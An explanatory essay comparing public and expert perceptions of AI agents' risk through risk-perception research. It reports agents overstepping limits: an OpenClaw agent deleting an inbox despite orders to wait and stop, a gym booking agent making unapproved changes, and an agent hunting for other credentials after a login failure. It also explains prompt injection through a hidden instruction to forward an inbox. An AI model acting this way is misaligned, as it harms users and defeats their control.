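# Why public enthusiasm and expert alarm about AI agents diverge

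## AI agents, their users and the experts who warn about them

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending email or buying things, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Software engineers were the first to use them widely. By late 2026 the large AI companies were also offering them as personal assistants that sort a customer's mail and keep track of errands.

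Many users give AI agents wide access and little supervision, against the advice of computer security experts. OpenClaw, a free agent, gained a devoted following within weeks, but Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested that the average user might want to stay away from it (Goldman, 2026, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*). Three months later, six government cyber security agencies from five countries told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to grant them broad access (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*).

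Opinion polls find the general public more worried about AI than the developers who build it. This complicates what otherwise looks like an ordinary case of laypeople underrating a danger that specialists can see. Much of the puzzle arises because the words "public", "expert" and "worried" each have several meanings.

### From chatbot to agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), written for the French data protection authority, points to around ten competing definitions in a single report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, while "agentic AI" generally means several agents working together over long periods. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*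 (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent more plainly as an AI system with tools that allow it to act. This definition suits questions of risk best, because it is easier to check which tools a system has than to agree on how much autonomy it shows.

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with an email copies the message into the chat, asks for a reply, reads the draft and pastes it into the mail program. Nothing goes out unless that person sends it. With an agent, the user connects the mail account once and then asks for a result, such as answering Bob about the weekend. The AI model produces a request to a search tool, ordinary software runs the search and returns the matching messages, and the model uses them to produce its next request. This cycle repeats until a reply goes out, and the user may see every step or none.

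To do all of this, the agent has to be able to read the user's mailbox and change things there. For most people, the mailbox holds bank notices, medical letters and the password-reset links for their other accounts. According to *How to let Claude send emails for you* (Vătu, 2026), Claude can read, label, archive, sort, forward and send messages once a user connects a Gmail account. The agent's software holds a credential, typically a token (a string of characters that works as a key). Many personal agents also keep files of notes about their user and run some tasks on a schedule, without a new request. Shea-Blymyer told Goldman that the more access people give such a system, the more interesting and dangerous it becomes.

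*Blame My AI Agent*, by the technology columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), shows how an enthusiast comes to give agents wide access. Siegler was testing three assistants at once, Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet, and had each send him a morning summary of what mattered in his inbox. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he had mostly stopped because the agents were good at separating important mail from noise. Although he trusts them with this task, he still refuses to let them write emails. He wants to know what goes out in his name and what he might be signing up for, and he finds reviewing their drafts tedious.

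### What can go wrong

AI agents can cause damage without an attacker. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find and book a place to stay that Bob recommended. The mailbox may contain messages from two Bobs, or two recommendations from one Bob, and the agent may book from the wrong message. It may also mix up dates from different points in a thread, or delete all the mail. How much a mistake matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A user can move an archived message back to the inbox but cannot take back a sent one, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action.

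An agent can also understand a request correctly and still do more than the user asked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this overeager behaviour and gives examples from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a software project). The agent set out to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned individuals about a case at a gym, which ABC News had reported. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, removed another customer from a waiting list, and then could not reverse the removal. The agency calls this specification gaming, which means that the system reaches the stated goal in a way that the person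 who set the goal did not want.

*CONTRA* (2026) searched for failures across 473 popular add-ons for personal agents and found that agents sometimes interpret an ambiguous instruction in its most extreme sense. It also found that a wrong tool call can lead to further calls that compound the first error. Because the study looked for failures, its findings show that these errors can happen but give little indication of how often they do in ordinary use.

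Clear wording does not always help either. Summer Yue directs alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing the inbox. She ordered it to stop twice, then ran to the computer to shut down the processes by hand. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. It also reports Yue's explanation that the instruction was lost in context compaction, when the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working with it. An instruction typed into a conversation is therefore a weak safeguard, because it works only while the model still has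 it and follows it. An account setting that forbids deletion would have worked regardless.

Attackers can also turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. It works because the model receives both its user's request and a stranger's email as text, and can mistake the email's contents for a request from the user. To attack an agent that reads email, an attacker needs only the victim's address. Suppose a message tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. If the agent reads it while searching for something else and treats it as a command, the attacker gets all the mail. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a variant in which an attacker uses a phishing email to make a mail-monitoring agent download malware. The software developer Simon Willison names accidental damage and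 prompt injection as the two safety problems to solve, and worries more about prompt injection. That ordering makes sense because an attacker, unlike an accident, can pick the most damaging action available and send the same message to thousands of inboxes.

Agents can expose or misuse credentials even without an attacker. An agent at Anthropic uploaded an engineer's login token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to an internal computing cluster. Another hit a login error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other keys that might work. The Australian Signals Directorate is more concerned with theft, which is easiest when an organisation never changes its keys, shares one key among several agents or protects its keys badly. A thief with an agent's key can do whatever the agent could do, and the activity logs will look normal because they show a trusted agent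 at work.

Anthropic's list of causes also includes a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. This is the least likely of the hazards for an agent that manages an inbox, but it is much closer to the centre of AI safety research. That is one reason researchers' warnings can sound as if they concern a different technology from the one that sorts newsletters.

### Permission prompts and auto-approve

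The most common safeguard is a permission prompt, a message in which an agent asks its user to allow or refuse one action. It might show the recipient and text of an email and wait for a click. Under auto-approve, the agent acts without asking each time. Users can also combine the two, for example by letting searches run automatically but requiring a prompt before the agent sends or deletes anything.

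Anthropic says on its help page for the Gmail connection that Claude asks for the user's approval by default, except in Auto mode. In that mode, an automated check reviews actions instead of the user, and Claude carries them out unless the check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. The launch of email sending in August drew objections even though approval is the default. TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* quotes one user who feared that an invented detail would reveal costs or another client's intellectual property, and who said that an apology from Claude would not win the client back.

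Defaults have since moved away from permission prompts. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions of its programming agent on individual and small-team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October, it announced the same change for most Claude apps. A growing number of people would therefore have to turn permission prompts back on if they wanted them.

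The case against prompts is that people stop reading them. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and its own records show users approving nearly every request. Psychologists' older term for losing attention to a repeated warning is habituation. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it sells the product that the prompts slow down, but Willison, who has no such interest, also accepts it. Prompts also help only users who can tell a harmful action from a routine one, and Shea-Blymyer doubts that most average users fully understand the security problems. With scheduled tasks, there may be nobody at the screen to answer a prompt, and *CONTRA* found that these tasks lead to unconfirmed actions more often than direct requests do.

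People who turn on auto-approve can still supervise their agent. Anthropic found that experienced users of its programming agent turn on auto-approve more often than beginners and also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of them seem to have switched from approving each action to watching the agent and interrupting it. That works for a programmer who sits in front of the agent, but it is less clear that it works for someone whose agent handles email overnight.

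### Which gap, and between whom

A claim that the public and the experts disagree about AI agents can refer to general concern, judged personal risk or behaviour. General concern is a view about AI and society, including jobs, fraud, war and loss of human control. Judged personal risk is what someone expects an agent to do to their own mail, money or reputation. Behaviour includes whether they connect the account, which permissions they grant and whether they read the prompts.

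People's general concern about AI can differ from both the personal risk they see in an agent and their willingness to use it. Someone may fear what AI will do to employment and still think, perhaps correctly, that an agent with read-only access to a mailing-list account can do them little harm. Someone else may rate the personal risk as high and accept it for the hours saved, so heavy use is poor evidence that the user thinks the agent is safe. Yue worked on the control of AI and still connected OpenClaw to her personal mail. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her* reported that she later called this a "rookie mistake". Her case alone cannot show how AI safety researchers usually behave, but it does show that knowing a person is concerned about AI is not enough to tell how they use it.

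The public, too, consists of different groups: non-users, users and bystanders. Non-users have never given an agent access to anything, and they base their opinions on news, conversation and whatever they know of chatbots. Users range from hobbyists who install OpenClaw on a spare computer to office workers whose employer switched an assistant on for them. Bystanders are people affected by someone else's agent, such as the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list, or people who write to Siegler and get no answer because an agent classified their message as unimportant. He tells them, half joking, to blame the agent. Most users are also bystanders to other people's agents, and a poll of the general public combines all three groups.

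Among the experts, AI developers build models and products, security researchers look for ways to attack and defend them, and AI safety researchers study whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend and how to keep them under control. These groups overlap, since AI companies employ all three, but their daily work has different aims. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, complained in NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress* that AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features, which makes it very hard for the security community to keep up.

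In research on risk, an expert judgment is one made by someone with professional knowledge of the hazard, and a lay judgment is one made by someone without it. By that standard, even an AI developer who has never worked on prompt injection gives something close to a lay judgment of its risks.

The direction of the gap depends on which groups one compares and which risk one asks them about. The public is more worried about AI in general than AI developers are, while security researchers are more worried than the enthusiasts who installed OpenClaw about the danger of running it at home. AI safety researchers and non-users may both call AI dangerous but have quite different events in mind. Even computer security professionals disagree among themselves. Goldman cites a survey by the software company Ivanti in which most of 1,200 security professionals reported at least some comfort with letting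 autonomous AI systems act without human oversight. Ivanti's own chief security officer said they should not be so comfortable.

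## How psychologists measure perceived risk

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much technological risk people will accept without surveying them. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that a society finds, through trial, error and later correction, an acceptable balance between the benefits of its technologies and the accidental deaths they cause. If so, researchers can infer people's preferences from statistics on what they already live with. Economists call this approach revealed preference.

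Starr's best-known conclusion is that the public accepts roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from imposed hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, 1986). He also concluded that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept an activity about eight times as dangerous if it brought twice the benefit.

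Starr's rule fits the enthusiasm for AI agents fairly well. Someone who installs OpenClaw at home has chosen the risk and expects a large benefit, while the gym customer who lost a waiting-list place to a stranger's agent had no choice and gained nothing. But the rule assumes that people have already learned about a risk through trial and error. Societies had decades to learn how cars harm people and to tighten safety rules, whereas personal agents have been in wide use for months. People may be using agents heavily now because they have not yet discovered the dangers. Even with older technologies, people may live with a danger only because they cannot avoid it.

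### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people Starr's question directly. In their approach, the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many qualities, and researchers then look for the few dimensions that summarise the ratings. The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013 and kept the original wording wherever they could.

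Participants rate 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group ranks them by risk of death, gives the safest a score of 10 and scores the rest in proportion, so one that seems twice as risky gets a 20. A second group scores their benefits to society in the same way. Both groups then judge whether each risk is acceptable, too high or could be higher, and by what factor. In 2013, the risk group gave motor vehicles a score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which implies an acceptable risk score of about 6.3 (50 divided by 7.9).

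These answers undercut Starr's assumption that existing levels of risk are acceptable to people. In half of all judgments in 1978, participants wanted the activity to be safer. By 2013 that share had dropped to about a quarter, perhaps because many of the 30 activities had become less dangerous.

Next, participants rate every hazard on nine seven-point scales. Five scales cover whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, and whether skill or care can prevent the harm. The other four cover whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it provokes gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

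The researchers average the answers, which gives nine numbers for each hazard. Many of the scales overlap. For instance, people who see a hazard as voluntary usually also see it as controllable and well understood. Factor analysis replaces the overlapping scales with a few combined dimensions that preserve most of the differences between hazards. Each scale has a loading on each dimension, a number between −1 and 1 that shows how strongly the two are correlated. Two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation in 1978 and 84% in 2013.

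Psychologists call these dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk runs from controllable, voluntary and limited harm to uncontrollable, involuntary and catastrophic harm. Unknown risk runs from familiar, observable and immediate harm to new, unobservable and delayed harm. Researchers can map each hazard by its position on both dimensions. On the 1978 map, nuclear power scored high on both. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the 30 hazards on unknown risk, although participants still rated its potential to kill many people at once at nearly 6 out of 7.

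Studies disagree more than textbook definitions suggest about whether voluntariness and control belong to the dread dimension or the unknown dimension. In the 1978 data, both loaded mainly on the unknown dimension, with voluntariness at 0.89 there and 0.03 on dread. In the 2013 data, control loaded strongly on dread (−0.88), and voluntariness loaded about equally on the two dimensions. Later studies by Slovic's group put both in dread risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that neither the 1978 nor the 2013 sample was large enough for an exact comparison.

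### Nuclear power, X-rays and the meaning of risk

In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979) asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and professional club, and experts in risk assessment to rate the risk of the 30 hazards. The students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and the club members ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power to be much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power as riskier.

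As with AI, whether the public or experts worry more about radiation depends on the particular risk. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently find the public more worried than most radiation experts about nuclear power and nuclear waste, but less worried about medical X-rays and radon, a naturally occurring radioactive gas. People may worry less about X-rays partly because they agree to have them and get a diagnosis from them.

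To find out what each group meant by "risk", the 1979 study compared the ratings with estimates of annual deaths, which were available for 25 of the 30 hazards. The experts' ratings correlated with deaths at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the lay groups' at 0.50 to 0.62. Ignorance of the death tolls does not fully explain the lower figures, because laypeople's estimates of annual deaths are somewhat like the technical ones. Their ratings of *risk* also rose with their ratings of how dreaded a hazard was and how likely a mishap was to kill. These two ratings, combined with the participants' own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the risk judgments of the students and League members almost perfectly. The experts' judgments were not related to any of the nine scales.

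The prospect of a disaster explained much or all of the discrepancy for nuclear power. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one-in-two-million chance of happening in the following year. The disagreement was partly a factual one about how bad an accident could get.

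Slovic and colleagues suggest that some conflicts over risk arise because experts and laypeople define the word differently. Two people can accept the same figures and still disagree about which hazard is riskier if one judges by annual deaths and the other by the worst possible accident.

With AI agents, experts and laypeople have partly switched roles. In 1979, experts counted ordinary losses, while laypeople thought about catastrophe. Today, security researchers often ask what the worst attacker could do with a connected mailbox, while users judge the risk by what the agent has done so far.

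### One feeling for risk and benefit

People may judge both risk and benefit from one overall feeling, rather than by thinking through nine qualities. Under this affect heuristic, something they like seems both useful and safe. In many surveys, people tend to rate hazards as less risky when they rate them as more beneficial. In reality, though, high risk probably goes with high benefit, because people would have little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that didn't benefit them.

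*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments testing whether feelings drive people's ratings of both risk and benefit. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated the risk and benefit of 23 hazards. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the others had no time limit. Time pressure leaves less room for weighing pros and cons, so if a feeling drives both ratings, the negative correlation between them should be stronger under time pressure. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings of the same hazard was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each person across hazards, the difference was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and only borderline significant.

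The second experiment tested whether changing people's judgments of benefit would change their judgments of risk, and the reverse. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only one type of text, about high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power described its independence from oil imports and its almost unlimited supply. It did not mention safety, so readers had no logical reason to change their risk ratings. Yet for all three technologies, average judged risk fell after the high-benefit text. Texts about risk had a matching effect on judged benefit. After students read that nuclear power had a good safety record, its judged risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and its judged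 benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Many students did not react this way. The texts changed the judgment they were meant to change in only half of 657 attempts. In those cases, the other judgment moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time. Texts describing low benefit did not raise the average judged risk of nuclear power or food preservatives. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, average risk and average benefit were uncorrelated across the 30 hazards, although separate groups judged risk and benefit, and each group was told to ignore the one it wasn't judging. Feeling is evidently one influence among several, and its strength depends on how researchers pose the question.

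The experiment still suggests that a demonstration in which an AI agent clears a crowded inbox could lower the risk that viewers see in connecting their own mail, even if it contains no information about security. But the results for low benefit were weak, so a critic who shows that an agent saves little time may not make anyone more careful.

### Where people place AI

In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to rate seven digital hazards, including generative AI (software that produces text, images or video). The researchers averaged five scales into a dread score and four into an unknown score, and also asked for an overall risk rating.

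| Hazard (1 to 7) | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of login details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar of the seven, but it ranked in the middle on dread and second lowest on overall risk. Workers who dreaded it more also judged it riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but how unknown they thought it was had almost no correlation with how risky they judged it (−0.05). Across Fox-Glassman and Weber's 30 hazards, those rated higher on unknown risk were even seen as less risky, and this effect was about as large as the opposite effect of dread. Novelty alone is therefore a poor explanation for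 public worry about AI.

People are more likely to see an accident as a warning of others when the hazard is unfamiliar. Slovic and colleagues asked 78 students to imagine an accident with one or two deaths for each of 30 hazards, and to rate how far it would serve as a warning that similar or worse accidents might follow. These ratings correlated 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but when a new car crashes because its steering is badly designed, they learn something about every car of that model. A serious accident with one AI agent could likewise change how people see all of them, because agents built on the same model may share its weaknesses.

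The Italian workers read a definition of generative AI that mentioned only creating content and gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and the image generator DALL·E as examples, so they were not rating agents. An email agent involves both generative AI, which they considered fairly mild, and the risks of phishing and stolen login details, which they rated among the worst hazards on the list. Their rating of such an agent may depend on which of these they thought of first.

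A much larger data set casts some doubt on this two-dimensional map. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected the Basel Risk Norms, which are ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the nine classic scales. Two dimensions again account for almost 80% of the variation, but the first accounts for nearly all of that, and the second adds only marginally more than the third, fourth or fifth. The first dimension includes dread and fatality, but also some of the scales that the earlier map grouped under unknown risk. The split between dread and unknown risk may therefore partly reflect which hazards the early studies chose.

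The nine scales themselves hold up better, together explaining about 82% of the variation in average risk ratings across the 1,004 items. The figure rose to 91% when Hussain and colleagues added a model built from free associations, the words that come to mind when people see a cue such as "vaccination". These associations evidently capture part of perceived risk that the questionnaire misses.

### Scoring an email agent

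Suppose a user and a security researcher each rate a personal email agent that can read, sort and send mail without asking for approval. The scores below are hypothetical. Email mishaps are rarely fatal, so two of the scales need new wording. The catastrophe scale here measures how many people a mishap harms at once, and the severity scale covers serious, irreversible losses.

| Scale | User | Security researcher |
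|---|---|---|
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 1 | 4 |
| Immediate (1) to delayed (7) | 2 | 5 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to those exposed | 3 | 6 |
| Known (1) or unknown (7) to science | 3 | 3 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 6 | 2 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 4 | 2 |
| Harms one person (1) or many at once (7) | 1 | 5 |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 2 | 4 |
| Serious, irreversible loss: certain not to happen (1) to certain (7) | 2 | 5 |

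The user gives voluntariness a 1 because they chose to install the agent. The researcher gives it a 4 because the people whose emails are in the inbox did not choose the agent. On control, the user thinks of the permissions they granted and the stop button, while the researcher thinks of an instruction hidden in an email that the agent reads overnight. The user pictures a mistake in one inbox, while the researcher pictures the same malicious message in thousands. The agent also seems partly familiar to the user because it resembles mail filters and automatic replies. The two agree only that science understands the risk, the researcher because prompt injection is well documented and the user because they assume the company understands its own product.

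Averaging these answers, as Carbone and colleagues did, gives the positions on the map. Control and newness run in the opposite direction from the other scales, so their scores are first subtracted from 8. The dread score is the average of voluntariness, control, number harmed, dread and severity, which is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.6 for the user and (4 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 4.8 for the researcher. The unknown score is the average of the other four scales, which is 3.0 for the user and 5.0 for the researcher.

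If the user gave the researcher's answers on voluntariness and felt control and changed nothing else, the user's dread score would rise from 1.6 to 3.0, closing almost half the gap between them. No scale here measures benefit, but it can still influence the answers through the affect heuristic. Someone who wakes up every day to a tidy inbox, as Siegler did, has a reason to like the agent and may therefore give lower answers on dread and severity. A researcher who deals with agents mainly as targets for attack has less reason to like them.

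However, people may still judge a hazard risky even if it is low on the map. Across the 30 hazards in the 1978 study, perceived risk had almost no correlation with voluntariness (0.08) or control (−0.04), but its correlation with dread was 0.64. In 2013 people did rate involuntary hazards as riskier. But once Fox-Glassman and Weber allowed for the other scales, people also rated *controllable* hazards as riskier, which is less surprising given that handguns and smoking were near the top of the list. If the user calls the email agent safe, it is probably more because they feel no dread and foresee no serious loss than because they feel in control. Choice and control may matter more to whether the user accepts the risk, which was Starr's question.

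### Averages, individuals and experts

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, the best-known critic of the psychometric paradigm, objected that its dimensions explain little of why one person sees more risk in a hazard than another does. The paradigm's impressive figures come from averaging dozens of people's ratings, which cancels out individual differences. Hazards such as handguns and food colouring can then fit the pattern closely even if the raters disagree widely.

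Slovic and colleagues had already found this problem in their own data. They took the ratings of 95 laypeople and checked, one hazard at a time, whether people who scored it higher on each of the nine scales also thought it riskier. Six of the scales had essentially no relationship to perceived risk. Dread had a correlation of at least 0.20 with perceived risk for 13 of the 30 hazards, and severity did for 22. The researchers called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals.

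They also gave reasons to expect low figures. Careless answers don't average out when there is only one person, and some people avoid the ends of a scale that others use freely. If everyone dreads nuclear power equally, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do. They pointed to an earlier survey in which Gardner and colleagues picked 367 people for their contrasting opinions, among them Sierra Club environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Many of the usual relationships did appear among individuals in that survey. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't make the map a good predictor of individuals. The map can help explain why email agents seem milder than nuclear power to most people, but it is much less likely to show which of two colleagues will turn on auto-approve.

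Critics can also object that participants answer only the questions researchers thought to ask. When the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people compare hazards directly, participants judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the scales were very different. Slovic and colleagues accepted that there is "no universal cognitive map". One user may compare an agent to a secretary, and another may compare it to a program that has their passwords, before either considers a question about control.

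In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the research comparing experts with laypeople and found only weak evidence that the two groups judge risk in systematically different ways. Part of the difficulty is that experts often differ from the lay sample in age, sex and education as well as in knowledge. *Rating the Risks* also shows how much laypeople can disagree with each other. Students ranked nuclear power first for risk, while business club members ranked it eighth and saw pesticides and spray cans as much safer than the other lay groups did. The repeated surveys that Slovic describes are good evidence that experts and laypeople differ on radiation, but they do not establish a general rule that would hold for AI.

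Experts also disagree with one another, and not only over evidence. Surveys in the 1990s found that toxicologists who worked for industry judged chemicals to be less dangerous than university toxicologists did. Expertise can also make people more confident about their own safety. Carbone and colleagues asked workers to compare their own risk of a cyber attack with that of people of the same age and computer skills. Both IT workers and other workers thought they were safer than their peers, but the IT workers' belief was stronger, averaging −1.12 on a scale from −2 to 2, against −0.56 for the others. The IT workers did report more careful habits, but they were comparing themselves with people of similar skill, and most of a group cannot be well below its own typical risk.

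### Judging without a record of losses

The experts' risk ratings in 1979 could follow annual deaths closely because somebody had counted or estimated the deaths from most of the hazards. The comparison was less reliable for hazards without a good count. The researchers found no figures for some hazards, including food colouring, and the estimates for nuclear power relied on what *Rating the Risks* calls "uncertain inferences about incompletely understood processes."

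AI agents also lack a long record of deaths, stolen money or leaked letters from which experts could estimate the risk. Security researchers have to reason from how attacks work, from tests and from a limited number of known incidents. AI safety researchers who worry about future agents with goals of their own have even less data. In 1986 Slovic and colleagues asked whether experts who must go beyond hard evidence face the same difficulties of judgment as laypeople. That question applies to nearly every expert who warns or reassures people about AI agents. Experts may still know far more than users about how things go wrong, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they cannot infer from that how often things go wrong.

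Personal experience with an agent is weaker evidence of its safety than it seems. Suppose an agent has run a mailbox for 200 days without a mishap. If the chance of a mishap is the same each day and independent of other days, this record rules out, with 95% confidence, only daily chances above about 1.5%. A 1.5% daily chance would still mean more than five mishaps a year on average. The record also provides hardly any evidence about an attack that nobody has yet tried on that mailbox.

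## How society amplifies or dampens concern about a hazard

Few users have had an AI agent wreck their own mailbox, so most people learn about the worst failures from reporters, companies, researchers and friends, who each choose what to repeat. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for how this relaying affects public concern. They wanted to connect research on individual judgment with research on media, institutions and culture.

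Some accidents that technical experts rate as minor cause great public alarm and expense, while some serious hazards bother hardly anyone. The social amplification of risk framework attributes both outcomes to the people and institutions that pass on information about a hazard, and raise or lower concern about it in the process. Lowering concern is called attenuation.

### From an event to its ripples

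The sequence begins with an event, such as an accident, a leak or the discovery of pollution. Signals about it reach what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations: the scientists who assess the risk, the authorities or companies that manage it, news media, campaign groups, opinion leaders, and circles of friends and colleagues. Each station ignores most of what it receives, interprets the rest according to its own values and passes on a new version. Ordinary readers do this too, and they discuss the risk with people they know before deciding whether to tolerate it or act against it.

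The coverage of Summer Yue's trouble with OpenClaw is a small example of amplification. The AI Incident Database recorded that her agent had attempted to delete emails, while Tom's Hardware reported in its headline that the agent had wiped her inbox. Tom's Hardware and 404 Media both mentioned her job in their headlines, which turned a story about lost email into one about whether anyone can control AI agents.

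Kasperson and colleagues suggest that four features of information about a hazard can raise concern. Heavy coverage may do so even when it is balanced, because repetition keeps attention on the hazard and brings earlier failures to mind. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone knows the facts. Dramatic details can also raise concern. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, reports warned that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. Words can raise concern through their associations, as when a waste site is called a "dump".

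The public's response to a hazard has secondary effects. The radiation released at Three Mile Island was thought unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident devastated the plant's owner and led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Such effects can reach people who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than a quarter.

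Society's response to a hazard sometimes changes the hazard itself. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, even though shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation. Adding many permission prompts after a scandal about AI agents could backfire in a similar way if users stopped reading them.

### Small accidents with large implications

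The signal value of an event is what it suggests about future events. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much wider alarm if people conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. Slovic and colleagues had their students rate signal value.

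Events without victims can also have high signal value. Kasperson and colleagues list examples and the message each may convey. If officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may infer that managers are concealing the risks. If scientists argue over whether a study is valid, people may conclude that the experts do not understand the hazard. If regulators say that a contaminant in the water supply is much less risky than other things, people may think the managers do not care who gets hurt. These pairings are hypotheses, and the article contains no measurements of how people reacted. An AI company that answers a story about a deleted inbox by citing a low average failure rate could get the same reaction as the regulators, even if its figure is right.

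Two thefts with equal losses can differ in signal value, or what they suggest about the wider risk. If a criminal guesses a weak password and empties an account, most people will see ordinary fraud. If an agent hands over the password because it followed an instruction hidden in a newsletter, the theft suggests that every mailbox connected to a similar agent has the same weakness. Distrust makes people more likely to adopt the more alarming interpretation. In *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, Kasperson (2012) attributed much of the wide effect of small radiation events to distrust.

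### Why some hazards stay hidden

In 1988 the standard examples of attenuation were indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and aflatoxins, highly carcinogenic mould toxins found in peanut butter. Kasperson and colleagues considered some attenuation necessary because nobody could get through a day while worrying about every risk in it. But it can also hold back protective measures that people need.

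In a 1991 chapter called *Hidden Hazards*, Roger and Jeanne Kasperson asked why hazards go unnoticed and described five kinds. "Global elusive" hazards build up slowly and cause harm in many places after a long delay. "Ideological" hazards are tied to values that a society cherishes, so people play down the harm and emphasise the benefits. "Marginal" hazards affect people at the edges of a society, out of sight of those at its centre. Much of the damage from "amplification-driven" hazards comes from the public response, which conventional risk assessments leave out. "Value-threatening" hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

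The first of these fits AI agents in one respect, because the everyday losses they cause are scattered across millions of accounts, and each looks like one person's bad luck. The harm often comes quickly, but the victim may not notice it. If an agent archives an invitation by mistake, the user doesn't know the invitation came. An agent can also forward a whole inbox to a stranger without the user seeing anything missing, since the messages are all still there.

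*From emergence to recoverability* (2026) describes hospital staff who cannot see whether the data on their screens are complete or up to date, and who therefore treat early signs of software failure as local nuisances. Their workarounds keep care going but make it less likely that anyone will report the fault. A user who retrieves a message that an AI agent misfiled and then rewords the instruction is doing much the same.

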